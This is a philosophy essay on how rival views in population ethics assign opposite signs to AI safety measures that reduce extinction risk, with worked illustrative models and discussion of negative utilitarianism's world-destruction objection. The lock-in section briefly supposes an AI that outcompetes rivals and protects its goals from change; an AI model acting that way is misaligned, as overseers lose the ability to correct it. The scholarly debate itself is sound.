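# AI safety interventions whose value changes sign across views in population ethics

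## What does it mean for an intervention's value to change sign?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live and who they will be. Decisions about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence can be such choices on a very large scale. An AI that wiped out humanity would prevent every later generation from existing, while an AI that people kept under control might help those generations grow vastly in number. Philosophers have proposed several ways of valuing populations of different sizes, and people who hold rival views can disagree about whether a safety measure is an improvement or a harm, as well as about how much it matters.

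On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. If future lives are good on the whole, human survival adds an enormous amount to that sum, so a measure that only lowers the chance of human extinction is very good. Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. Some future people would suffer however well most lives went, and no amount of happiness elsewhere would make up for it, so the same measure can make the expected outcome worse. J. J. C. Smart used this consequence as an objection to negative utilitarianism in 1958. He imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly, and argued that a negative utilitarian would have to approve of its use, since anyone left alive would suffer at some point. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that this argument leaves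 out animals, which would go on suffering after humans had gone. Strictly, negative utilitarianism favours the end of every creature with welfare, and human extinction only as part of that, so lowering the chance of human extinction is not necessarily bad on this view.

An intervention's value changes sign, then, when the intervention makes the expected outcome better on one view and worse on another.

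### Shifting probability between futures

A safety measure does not settle which future comes about. It moves probability from some futures to others, and a view of population ethics supplies the value of each. Number the possible futures 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write p₁ for the probability of the first and V₁ for its value on some view. The expected value is then p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + p₃V₃ + …, and a measure that changes the probabilities by Δp₁, Δp₂, Δp₃ and so on is worth

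Δp₁V₁ + Δp₂V₂ + Δp₃V₃ + …

If the sum is positive, the intervention improves the expected outcome on that view. The changes in probability add up to zero, because any probability added to one future is taken from others. Adding the same constant to every V therefore does not change the sum, so one can set the value of extinction to 0 without prejudging the result.

Two forecasters could agree on every probability in this formula and still give the measure opposite signs, because the Vs come from ethics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might end civilisation, makes the point about a similar equation. Expected loss equals the probability of a catastrophe times the average loss if it happens, and the identity holds whatever value one puts on humanity's future. (Averaging is itself a choice. As Mogensen notes, one could accept all the values and still reject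 expected value as the way to rank uncertain prospects.)

The formula also shows why promoting survival is difficult to evaluate, since someone who prevents an extinction can't choose which kind of survival follows. Pettigrew argues in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) that any effort to secure a long happy future also raises the chance of a long miserable one. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on worst-case outcomes, compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures. Views in population ethics disagree about the value of those futures, and therefore about whether reducing extinction risk is worthwhile.

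### How the views value a population

An axiology is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. As the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Population axiology*, each outcome is an entire history, from the remote past to the remote future, so its population is everyone who ever lives in it. Each person has a lifetime welfare, a number representing how good their life is for them, with zero as the threshold at which a life becomes worth living.

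The number of people is N, their lifetime welfare levels are w₁ to w_N, and the average of those levels is w̄. The amounts of suffering in their lives are s₁ to s_N, and c is a fixed level of welfare.

| View | Value of an outcome | Change in value from adding one life with welfare w and suffering s, others unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Total | w₁ + … + w_N = N × w̄ | w |
| Average | (w₁ + … + w_N) / N = w̄ | (w − w̄) / (N + 1) |
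| Critical-level | (w₁ − c) + … + (w_N − c) = N × (w̄ − c) | w − c |
| Negative utilitarian | −(s₁ + … + s_N) | −s |

The views in the last column disagree about adding a happy person. Under the total view, it is always an improvement. Under the average view, it depends on how well off everyone else is. Under a critical-level view, it is an improvement only if the new person's lifetime welfare exceeds the critical level c, which defenders usually set above zero. Under negative utilitarianism, it is at best neutral.

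Each of these answers has counterintuitive implications. The total view implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, however happy, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. A positive critical level blocks that result, because lives just above zero then subtract from the total. But suppose the critical level c is 5. Adding a hundred people at +3 lowers the value by 200, while adding one person in misery at −50 lowers it by only 55, so adding the miserable life is better. This is called the Sadistic Conclusion, and the average view implies it too. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* argues that critical-level views cannot entirely avoid repugnant conclusions either. Several philosophers have proved that no axiology satisfies every condition on certain short lists, even though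 each condition looks compelling on its own. Choosing a view, in Greaves's words, comes down to "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up". The disagreement is therefore unlikely to end soon, and anyone who wants to act on these questions has to do so while it continues.

On the average view, w̄ averages over everyone who ever lives, so the value of a new life depends partly on how the ancient Egyptians fared. Greaves (2016), in *Extinction risk and population ethics*, counts this against the view. As the table shows, a new life raises the average exactly when w is greater than w̄, so the existing average acts as a critical level. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, generalised this observation. The lives that a given choice cannot affect, whether past, distant or future, make up its background population. When that population is large enough,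 the average view converges with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average welfare.

Negative utilitarianism is the strictest of the suffering-focused views, which give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes milder versions that allow an act to increase suffering if it also brings about a much greater amount of good. Few contemporary philosophers take the strict version seriously, according to Mogensen, though many respectable theories keep some of the idea behind it, that suffering demands a kind of response that the absence of pleasure does not. The strict version is useful here mainly as a limiting case, because its verdicts are easy to compute.

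Person-affecting views vary, but they share the idea that what matters is how outcomes affect particular people, so creating happy people is not in itself a gain. In 1973, Jan Narveson described this as being "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Many who find this attractive also accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes things worse but adding a happy life does not make things better. Under presentism, a simpler view, only people who already exist count.

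These views lead to very different attitudes to extinction. In her 2016 talk, Greaves contrasts a "dismissive" attitude, on which early extinction is bad only because of the pain and suffering it involves, with a "serious" one, on which the absence of all the good lives that would have followed is an astronomically larger loss. She traces the first to person-affecting views and the second to the total view, and sides with the second, arguing that nobody has stated a person-affecting axiology precisely without absurd results. Defenders of person-affecting views have replies, and there is a long debate about whether neutrality about new lives makes extinction a minor matter.

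### Extinction risk, existential risk, s-risk and lock-in

Writers on AI safety use a few terms for the outcomes they want to prevent, and some of these terms already imply a particular view of how to value populations.

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the worry is about premature extinction. Greaves adds that it would not in itself be alarming if our descendants evolved into a new species or moved to other planets.

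Existential risk is a broader notion, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is the chance of extinction or of a permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, puts irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias in the same category. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently.

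An s-risk, or suffering risk, is the chance of suffering on a cosmic scale. AI is relevant to s-risks partly because it might allow a civilisation to create huge numbers of digital minds, which may or may not be able to suffer. Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions, whether good or bad, become close to permanent. DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI that outcompetes its rivals and then protects its goals from any change.

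These categories overlap. *Risks of astronomical suffering* classes s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's definition, and observes that people fear s-risks because of the bad experiences they would cause, but fear most existential risks because of the good experiences they would prevent. The classification is too broad, because the two notions use different standards. A future could contain a vast amount of suffering and, on the total view, still keep most of its potential value because far more people flourished in it.

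The definition of existential risk also contains a value judgement, because someone must decide what counts as potential value. One common approach defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction. Greaves points out that such events are very bad only if premature extinction is very bad, which is disputed. A negative utilitarian therefore can't tell whether a project is good just from the claim that it "reduces existential risk".

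### An illustrative model

A small invented example with three futures makes the disagreements easier to follow. Lives are counted in billions and lifetime welfare in units, so values are in billions of units. None of the numbers is a forecast.

| Future | Future lives | Their welfare | Total welfare | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed future | 1,000 | 990 at +10, 10 at −50 | +9,400 | 500 |
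| Bad future | 1,000 | 900 at −10, 100 at −50 | −14,000 | 14,000 |

If humanity survives, the mixed future follows with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1. On the total view, survival is worth 0.9 × 9,400 − 0.1 × 14,000 = +7,060 compared with extinction. On negative utilitarianism, it is worth −(0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 14,000) = −1,850. On a critical-level view, we subtract c for each of the 1,000 billion lives that either future contains, which gives 7,060 − 1,000c. This is positive if c is below 7.06, but it is −940 if c is 8, so the sign can change even between two views that both add up welfare and give suffering no special priority.

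Applying the average view also requires knowing the average welfare of the background population. The lives that survival adds have an expected average welfare of 7.06, and survival raises the expected overall average only if the background average is below 7.06.

The model simplifies by assuming that happy lives contain no suffering and miserable lives no happiness, which is not true of any actual life. Leaving suffering out of the happy lives makes survival look better on negative utilitarianism than it should. If each happy life also contained one unit of suffering and one extra unit of happiness to balance it, the total view's figure would stay at +7,060, but the negative utilitarian figure would fall from −1,850 to −2,741. The model also leaves out the deaths of people now alive and assumes that extinction leaves no animals or AI systems that can suffer. The results also depend heavily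 on the assumed probabilities. If the chance of the bad future given survival were above about 40 per cent, survival would be a loss on the total view too. The model does not settle whether the actual future will be good.

Interventions usually shift probabilities by small amounts, so the more useful figures are for a single percentage point.

| Shift of one percentage point | Total | Critical-level | Negative utilitarian |
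|---|---|---|---|
| From extinction to survival | +70.6 | 70.6 − 10c | −18.5 |
| From the bad to the mixed future | +234 | +234 | +135 |

Comparing the sizes of values across views takes a further assumption that comparing their signs does not. Greaves and Ord explain in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that one can multiply all of a theory's values by a million without changing anything the theory implies, so the theories by themselves fix no exchange rate between them. Without such an assumption, the total view's 70.6 in the first row can't be said to outweigh the 18.5 in the same row.

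### Changing how many lives there are, and changing how they go

*The Future Might Not Be So Great*, an essay that questions the priority of preventing extinction, distinguishes population risks, which affect the number of individuals in the long-term future, from quality risks, which affect how well their lives go. The two rows of that table correspond to this distinction. Moving probability from extinction to survival changes the number of lives, while moving it from the bad future to the mixed one changes only their quality, because both futures contain 1,000 billion lives.

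The total, average and critical-level views can disagree about whether an intervention is good only if it changes how many lives there will be. Their formulas are N × w̄, w̄ and N × (w̄ − c), so if N stays the same, all three rise and fall with w̄. Greaves and Ord make the same observation about the total and average views, which can disagree only when the size of the whole population, past, present and future, varies. In the model, a shift of one point from the bad to the mixed future is worth +234 on the total view and on every critical-level view, because c drops out of the comparison. If the background population is B billion, the same shift raises the expected average by 234 / (B + 1,000) units, which is positive for any B.

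Suffering-focused writers divide interventions in much the same way. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* acknowledges that pure extinction prevention can look risky to people who prioritize s-risks, since it may make the future larger without making it better. It also argues that nearly everyone can welcome reducing s-risks, all else being equal. Knutsson (2025) thinks it is wrong to impose extreme suffering on someone for the sake of a pure benefit, and in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* he finds moral problems with various measures to prevent extinction.

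Few real interventions are pure cases, though. A safer AI design might make survival both more likely and better, and then the sign depends on the proportions. In the model, a measure that moves one point from extinction to survival has a value of −18.5 on negative utilitarianism. If it also moves about 0.14 of a point from the bad future to the mixed one, its value rises to zero, and any larger shift makes it positive on that view too. Claims of common ground therefore depend on the "all else equal" condition, and on the assumption that one can tell what else a measure will change.

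The rule that fixing the number of lives removes the dispute has two exceptions. One is a trade-off between happiness and suffering. Suppose that, in the mixed future, a change in how society runs leaves the same people in existence but raises the 990 billion happy lives from +10 to +11 and lowers the 10 billion miserable ones from −50 to −60. Total welfare rises by 890, so the change is good on the total, average and critical-level views, but it is bad on negative utilitarianism because suffering rises by 100.

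The other exception comes from views that ignore future people. No one in the model's three futures has been born yet, so on presentism all three have the same value, and moving probability from the bad future to the mixed one has zero value, neither positive nor negative. Greaves regards this as a decisive objection to presentism, because it implies that a future in which everyone lives in bliss is no better than one in which everyone lives in hell, provided that none of them exists yet. But if the intervention also makes people alive today worse off, say by postponing medicines that advanced AI would have brought them, then on presentism its value is negative, even if it spares a thousand billion future people a miserable life.

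## When do total, average and critical-level views favour preventing extinction?

The total, average and critical-level views all count the welfare of people who don't exist yet, and if humanity survives, there could be far more of them than there are people alive now. On each view, the case for preventing extinction depends mainly on how well their lives are likely to go. For these future lives to count in favour of preventing extinction, their average welfare must be above zero on the total view, above the critical level c on a critical-level view, and above the average for everyone else who ever lives on the average view.

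### The astronomical-value argument

Bostrom, Nick Beckstead, and Greaves with William MacAskill have all developed the total-view case for preventing extinction. Suppose that ten billion people live in each century for the next million years, which makes 10¹⁴ future lives. On the total view, each life adds its own welfare to the value of the outcome, however many others there are and however late it comes. If the average future life has welfare w̄, extinction now would forfeit 10¹⁴ × w̄, and lowering the chance of extinction by Δp gains Δp × 10¹⁴ × w̄ in expectation. When Δp is one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, the expected gain equals the welfare of a million average future lives. Hardly anything else the same effort could achieve would come close, so preventing extinction takes priority.

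Other versions use much larger numbers. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes a calculation in which Bostrom assumed one billion people on Earth for a billion years. That gives 10¹⁶ lives and makes the same tiny reduction worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom estimates 10⁵² lives for a civilisation that settles space and creates digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost fourteen cents per life saved, in expectation.

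Thorstad thinks such figures are too high by many orders of magnitude, even on the total view. Humanity has even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving for a billion years only if the risk of extinction is below about two in a million per century. Many advocates of the argument put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. If it stayed at 20 per cent, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries rather than ten thousand, and escaping one particular danger would gain correspondingly less. In one set of estimates for a biosecurity programme, this correction raises the cost of each year of life saved from between $31 and $1,600 to between $12,500 and $625,000. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank extinction prevention above malaria nets, but preventing extinction would still be a gain on the total view, because it would still add good lives, though fewer of them.

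A negative w̄ would. Multiplying by 10¹⁴ magnifies the average life whether that life is good or bad. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, states the condition plainly: adding to the expected number of future people is an improvement as long as their lives are likely to have positive moral value on average. Making extinction a priority takes more than that, and the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies the scope of moral concern, describes the necessary assumption as a "highly positive" expected value. (Some theorists, as Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, notes, think that the existence of humanity has value apart from anyone's welfare. For them survival could be good even if w̄ were slightly below zero.)

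In the illustrative model, let q be the probability that the bad future follows if humanity survives. On the total view, survival is then worth 9,400(1 − q) − 14,000q, or 9,400 − 23,400q. This is zero when q is 9,400/23,400, the threshold of about 40 per cent mentioned earlier. The threshold assumes that the two futures have equal populations. If the bad future contained ten times as many people at the same levels of welfare, its total would be −140,000, and even at the model's original probability of 10 per cent, survival would be worth 8,460 − 14,000 = −5,540. Because the total view gives more weight to futures with more people, survival can have negative expected value even if most possible futures are good.

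### Is the average future life likely to be good?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz defended the premise at length in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They work mostly within the total view and focus on futures in which humans or their descendants settle space, since those futures contain nearly all of the expected lives.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first suppose that humanity spreads much as it is today. For each person now alive, there are three or four farmed land animals, about thirteen farmed fish, about ten thousand vertebrates in all, and at least a hundred million insects and spiders. They judge that human lives are probably good on average, that farmed animals' lives are probably bad, and that wild animals' lives are very hard to assess but potentially bad. The total value of the future therefore depends on how much each animal counts. It was positive when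 they weighted animals by their number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a person's neurons counts for a millionth of a person under the first rule but a thousandth under the second, and there are enough small animals for this to reverse the total. Other guesses in the calculation could also change the sign, so it gives little support to the view that the future would be good or to the view that it would be bad.

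Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument concerns the values of whoever controls the future. Those values might match the ones we would hold after careful reflection, oppose them, or be unrelated to them. The range of possible preferences is so wide that agents who don't share our values are much more likely to be indifferent to what we care about than to want the reverse. Some future agents will therefore create good things on purpose, and very few will create terrible things on purpose. They conclude that the good futures probably contain more net value than the bad ones contain net disvalue. They accept that indifference can cause immense harm, as in factory farming, which came from a taste for meat rather than a wish to hurt animals.

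Digital minds could make either side of this balance much larger. Powerful agents might create huge numbers of sentient programs to carry out tasks, without much concern for how they feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are fairly hopeful even here. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because a single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can help it as much. Designed minds need not inherit that imbalance, and slight concern from their makers might be enough to make their lives pleasant. Agents who cared about welfare could also create minds purely to be happy, which would yield far more happiness from the same resources than minds built for work.

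The essay drew several replies, including *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*. Some critics reject the total view and prioritise suffering, but several of their objections apply even if one accepts the total view.

One objection is that good futures may be harder to make than bad ones. Many people who expect a wonderful future think value is complex: a really good world needs freedom, knowledge, friendship and much else together, and a world with only some of these is much less good. Suffering needs no such combination to be very bad. If that's right, agents who share only part of our values will produce much that we consider bad and little that we consider good. The objection is weaker against someone who thinks happiness alone is enough, since simple, happy minds would have full value on that view.

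Critics also doubt that kind values will prevail, because the values that dominate the far future will be the ones that spread most effectively. A drive to multiply can spread very well without any concern for the welfare of the beings it creates. Brauner and Grosse-Holz respond that competition will favour patience over selfishness, because altruists who plan far ahead will gain power just as selfish agents do. But patient agents could have almost any long-term aim, including a cruel one.

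Someone in 1921 who extrapolated from moral progress would not have predicted factory farming. Digital minds may seem even stranger to us than animals, so concern for them may take even longer to develop. Space settlement could also spread wildlife, or simulations of it. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets with wild animals adds, in expectation, as many animals as there are on Earth, which is bad on the total view only if their lives are bad.

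The asymmetry between deliberate good and deliberate harm is plausible as a claim about motives, but it is much weaker evidence about side effects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list the relative scale of intended and unintended effects as a key unanswered question. They think space settlement is positive in expectation on "the majority, but not overwhelming majority, of welfarist views".

### If humans were gone

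The illustrative model gives extinction a value of 0, which assumes that nothing that mattered would happen afterwards. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that this undervalues survival, because the universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve.

They give a rough estimate that counts only harm and its relief. They assume a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about, and that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on relieving harm. They also assume that future agents spend forty times as much on aims we would endorse as on aims directly opposed to them. In expectation, about 2.5 per cent of resources would then create new harm and about 5 per cent would relieve existing harm, so humanity would relieve twice as much harm as it caused.

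Critics find the ratio of forty to one too generous, since many attempts to help might spread life, and suffering with it. At ten to one, 10 per cent of the resources create harm and only 4.5 per cent relieve it. The two shares are equal at twenty-one to one. Nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether the future ratio will be above or below that. The total view favours survival more than this calculation suggests, because it also counts the happiness that altruists would create with their remaining resources.

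Another civilisation might also settle the space that humans left empty, whether it came from aliens, from some species that evolved on Earth later, or from the AI that had wiped humans out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such a civilisation to share fewer of our values, so that even people who are pessimistic about human settlement have some reason to prefer it to the alternative. How strong a reason depends on two numbers. Give human settlement a value of −1, and suppose that after extinction some other civilisation takes over with probability p and produces −x. Extinction is then worth −px, and survival is better only if x is greater than 1/p. With a 10 per cent chance of a takeover, the other civilisation would have to be more than ten times as bad as ours. (Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that work on dangers other than AI averts lesser catastrophes, from which civilisation might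 recover with worse values.)

### Displaced wildlife and farmed chickens

Human survival also affects the animals on Earth. Populations of wild land vertebrates have shrunk by an average of 28 per cent over about forty years, and those of marine vertebrates by 22 per cent. Mogensen considers what this means for the total view if those animals' lives were worth living. Each life might be worth very little, because it is short and exposed to hunger, disease and predators, but without humans there could be an enormous number of them. Choosing humanity over wildlife would then resemble choosing a smaller, happy population over a vast one with lives barely worth living. The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, so it favours the vast population if it is large enough.

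If wild animals' lives are bad on the whole, displacing them counts in favour of human survival instead. There is some reason to fear that they are bad, since many species produce far more offspring than can survive, and almost all of the young die before they reproduce. Mogensen regards this evidence as far from conclusive. It is also uncertain whether humans would decrease or increase the number of wild animals over very long periods, because the Sun will grow bright enough to threaten the whole biosphere in roughly a billion years, and perhaps only an advanced civilisation could protect it.

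Farming raises a similar problem. In 2007, American farms raised nearly nine billion broilers, or meat chickens. Many writers think broilers' lives are not worth living, since the birds grow so top-heavy that they spend most of the day lying down, often in dirty litter. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk disagree. They point out that the birds have ample food and water, and that only about 5 per cent die before slaughter. Perhaps the average broiler's life is only slightly worse than nothing. Even so, on the total view, if a human life has welfare +10 and a chicken's life has −0.1, 101 chickens are enough to outweigh the human.

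Lexical total utilitarianism avoids this result. It gives each life two numbers, (a, b), where a measures something like John Stuart Mill's "higher pleasures" and b measures the lower ones. It adds up the a's and b's separately across a population. The population with the larger total of a is better, and b only breaks ties. A person at (10, 0) together with a million chickens at (0, −0.1) comes to (10, −100,000), which is better than an empty world at (0, 0) because 10 is greater than 0. Adding more chickens never changes this. No number of mildly contented wild animals at (0, 0.1) could outweigh the person either. Both animal arguments against human survival can therefore fail on this view.

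Mogensen calls this a new way to resist some arguments that extinction would be desirable. But this response depends on which harms belong in *b*. Someone might reasonably think that *a* is negative for a life of torment or slavery, in which case the bad future in the illustrative model could still outweigh the mixed one. Similarly, if a chicken's misery lowered *a* even slightly, enough chickens would outweigh the person.

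### How a critical level raises the bar

A positive critical level, c, makes survival harder to justify. In the illustrative model, where the bad future has a 10 per cent chance, survival is a loss if c is above 7.06. If the bad future instead has probability q, the expected welfare of a future life is 9.4 − 23.4q, and survival is a gain only if q is less than (9.4 − c)/23.4.

| Critical level c | Probability of the bad future above which survival is a loss (illustrative model) |
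|---|---|
| −1 | 44% |
| 0 (total view) | 40% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 7.06 | 10% |
| 9.4 | 0% |

With a critical level of 5, then, survival is a gain only if the chance of the bad future is below 19 per cent, about half of what the total view can tolerate. (Nobody sets out to defend a negative level like the one in the top row, but the average view can produce one.)

A positive critical level, c, blocks the Repugnant Conclusion and also favours one long, unified life over several short ones with the same total welfare. One life at +10 contributes 10 − c, while two lives at +5 contribute 10 − 2c.

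That preference for long lives could matter a lot if minds become easy to copy. The economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy made up mainly of emulated minds, which are software copies of scanned human brains. He expects short-lived copies called "spurs" to do most of the work, each existing for a few minutes or hours to finish one task. Suppose that a human life of 80 years has welfare +10, and that a spur lasting one hour is just as happy from moment to moment. Eighty years contain about 700,000 hours, so the spur's lifetime welfare is about 0.000014. A billion spurs would then add about 14,000 units of value on the total view, but subtract almost 5 billion on a critical-level view with c at 5. Mogensen concludes that Hanson's future looks like a moral catastrophe on a positive critical-level view, even if the spurs enjoy their lives.

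The conclusion assumes that each spur is a separate individual. If a spur is instead a short episode in the life of the person it came from, creating it adds no life to the population, and there is no critical level c to subtract for it. Personal identity is unclear in cases like this, so whether an entire future has positive or negative value could depend on what makes someone the same person over time.

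Most wild animals probably fall below the critical level as well, even if their lives are worth living. In that case nearly every animal birth makes the world worse, and the displacement of wildlife by humans counts in humanity's favour. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed a lower critical level for species with less integrated lives, falling to zero for creatures that live only in the present. Mogensen objects that this brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, since a large enough number of ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any population of happy humans.

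### The average view depends on everyone else

Suppose that B lives will exist whatever we do, and that their average welfare is b. Their total welfare is Bb. If human survival adds N lives with average welfare w, the total becomes Bb + Nw, shared among B + N lives. The average therefore changes by

(Bb + Nw)/(B + N) − b = N(w − b)/(B + N).

N and B + N are both positive, so the change is positive exactly when w is greater than b. The background average therefore acts as a critical level.

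The average view still differs from a critical-level view over how much population size matters. The fraction N/(B + N) cannot exceed 1, so once a future contains many more lives than the background, making it larger hardly affects the average. When the outcome is uncertain, this can change whether survival counts as good or bad. In the version of the illustrative model in which the bad future is ten times as populous, survival had a value of −5,540 on the total view, which is the critical-level view with c = 0. If the background has an average of zero and consists of 100 billion lives, roughly the number of humans who have ever lived, survival raises the expected average by about 6.3 units, so the average view favours it. If the background instead consists of 10¹⁷ lives with the same average, survival lowers the expected average by a minute amount, so the average view opposes it, as the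 total view does.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* proves this convergence in general. If the critical-level view with c = b ranks adding one population above adding another, the average view does too once the background population is large enough. The relative sizes of the differences in value also converge, so the result extends to gambles.

The background population is certainly large if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. These numbers are larger than many estimates of the future human population on Earth, but far smaller than 10⁵² digital lives. A much more speculative possibility is that many civilisations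 exist, in which case at least 99 per cent of them should be beyond any region that humans could reach and would also belong to the background.

Tarsney and Thomas illustrate how much the background matters with a case in which ten billion people are alive today with average welfare 1, and 10¹⁷ future people would have average welfare 2. The background average is zero, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that prevents those future lives. The table uses their results to show how much average welfare the present generation should be willing to give up to reduce that chance by one in a hundred million.

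| View | Background lives | Acceptable loss of average welfare today |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.00000002 |
| Average | 10¹³ | 0.00004 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 0.2 |
| Critical-level, c = 0 | any number | 0.2 |

On the average view, if there are no background lives, humanity's survival matters fairly little compared with the welfare of people now alive. With 10²⁰ background lives, the view implies that the present generation should give up a fifth of its welfare for a minute reduction in extinction risk. The middle figure of 10¹³ background lives comes from counting past mammals, weighted by lifespan and number of neurons.

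On the average view, the sign depends on b, the average welfare of background lives. If most of those lives belonged to wild animals whose welfare was slightly below zero, the average view would behave like a critical-level view with a slightly negative level. Human survival could then be an improvement even if future lives were, on average, not quite worth living. In the illustrative model, a background average of −1 raises the tolerable chance of the bad future from 40 to 44 per cent if the background is large or the futures are equally populous. If the background instead consisted mainly of flourishing alien civilisations, b might be high enough to make human extinction an improvement even if everyone who would have lived was happy.

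Derek Parfit showed how strange this is with an extreme case in which most people are in torment and their children would suffer slightly less than they do. The average view implies that it would be better for them to have children. Most population ethicists find this very implausible, but Mogensen and colleagues found that non-philosophers are less sure. Participants tended to approve of adding miserable people if this raised the average when they compared concrete populations. When asked about the idea in the abstract, they rated it slightly bad on average, at 3.31 on a scale where 1 meant very bad and 4 neutral.

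### Should distant lives matter to the decision?

Many philosophers object that the welfare of dinosaurs or aliens has no bearing on whether humanity should survive. An average view can meet this objection by averaging only over lives that our actions could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that this restriction can make two people with the same values work against each other.

Suppose Ana acts today and Ben acts tomorrow, and each averages only over lives that have not ended when they choose. Ana must create either one person with welfare 0, whose life will be over before Ben chooses, or one person with welfare −1, who will still be alive. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ana creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, which gives Ana an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben must count that life, so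 he gets a higher average by creating the three people at 5. This gives Ana an average of 3.5, so she creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives Ana an average of 3.75 and Ben an average of 5.

Mogensen defends the average view differently, arguing that dependence on distant lives is very hard to avoid entirely, because it returns when we ask how to evaluate risk. Someone who accepts the total view but is cautious might rank gambles by the expected square root of the world's total welfare. Suppose they can have either a certain gain of 40 units or an even chance of gaining 100 or nothing. In an otherwise empty universe they take the certain gain, which scores 6.3 against 5. If distant lives already contribute 10,000 units, they prefer the gamble, which scores 100.25 against 100.20. The distant lives change their choice, even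 though the total view values each gain the same with or without those lives. Someone who simply maximises expected total welfare, or expected welfare above a fixed critical level, doesn't face this problem, so the defence works best against critics of the average view who also want to be cautious about risk.

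## Do suffering-focused views count human survival as a harm?

On the views covered so far, enough happiness can outweigh the suffering that comes with human survival. Suffering-focused views either deny this or require much more happiness to outweigh the same suffering. On negative utilitarianism, the strictest of these views, survival looks like a harm.

### Smart's objection and the replies to it

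Ninian Smart raised the objection about the painless weapon in 1958, and his brother J. J. C. Smart later endorsed it. Ninian was answering Karl Popper, who had written that ethics should aim for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Mogensen notes that Popper later rejected the interpretation of his words on which only suffering counts. Knutsson (2019), in *The World Destruction Argument*, traces the objection back to 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it against his own theory.

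Smart gave some thought to the animals that his weapon would leave alive, since he called its user their saviour as well as humanity's. Knutsson lists several ways human extinction could fail to reduce suffering. Wild animals would have more room to multiply, and nobody would be left who might learn to help them. Even if every sentient creature on Earth died, new ones could evolve, a possibility that came up in a 1963 symposium between Harry Acton and John Watkins. *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (Tabatabaei, 2026) reassesses Smart's argument and returns to Acton and Watkins.

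Under negative utilitarianism, unlike the total view, the case for having fewer wild animals does not depend on whether their lives are worth living. Even a contented deer suffers now and then, so if humans reduce the number of wild animals in the long run, this always counts in favour of human survival. In the illustrative model, survival brings 1,850 units of expected suffering, so negative utilitarianism would favour it if wild animals would suffer over 1,850 units more without humans than with them.

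This reply defeats the argument as Smart stated it, but a critic can restate the argument with a weapon that permanently ends all sentient life. Knutsson's main defence is that rival theories have the same problem. On the total view, it would be right to kill everyone painlessly if slightly happier beings took their place, even if the victims lived in a paradise without suffering. Dale Jamieson described this "replacement argument" in 1984, and philosophers have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite Smart's. Knutsson finds killing for the sake of extra happiness harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering.

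That is a fair answer to anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism for condoning mass killing and then adopts the total view, but it does not resolve the question of survival. The total view favours replacing happy people only if the replacements have more total welfare, whereas negative utilitarianism ranks an empty world above a blissful one with a single headache.

Some defenders accept even that. Knutsson believes that positive well-being does not exist. When he examines the best moments of his life, he finds relief but nothing he would call above neutral. If he is right, an empty world lacks nothing of value. Few people describe their lives this way, but the strict view has had more academic sympathisers than its reputation suggests. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, cites Watkins, who called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian". It also cites Gustaf Arrhenius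 and Krister Bykvist, who counted themselves members of the negative utilitarian family although they had also endorsed the world-destruction objection.

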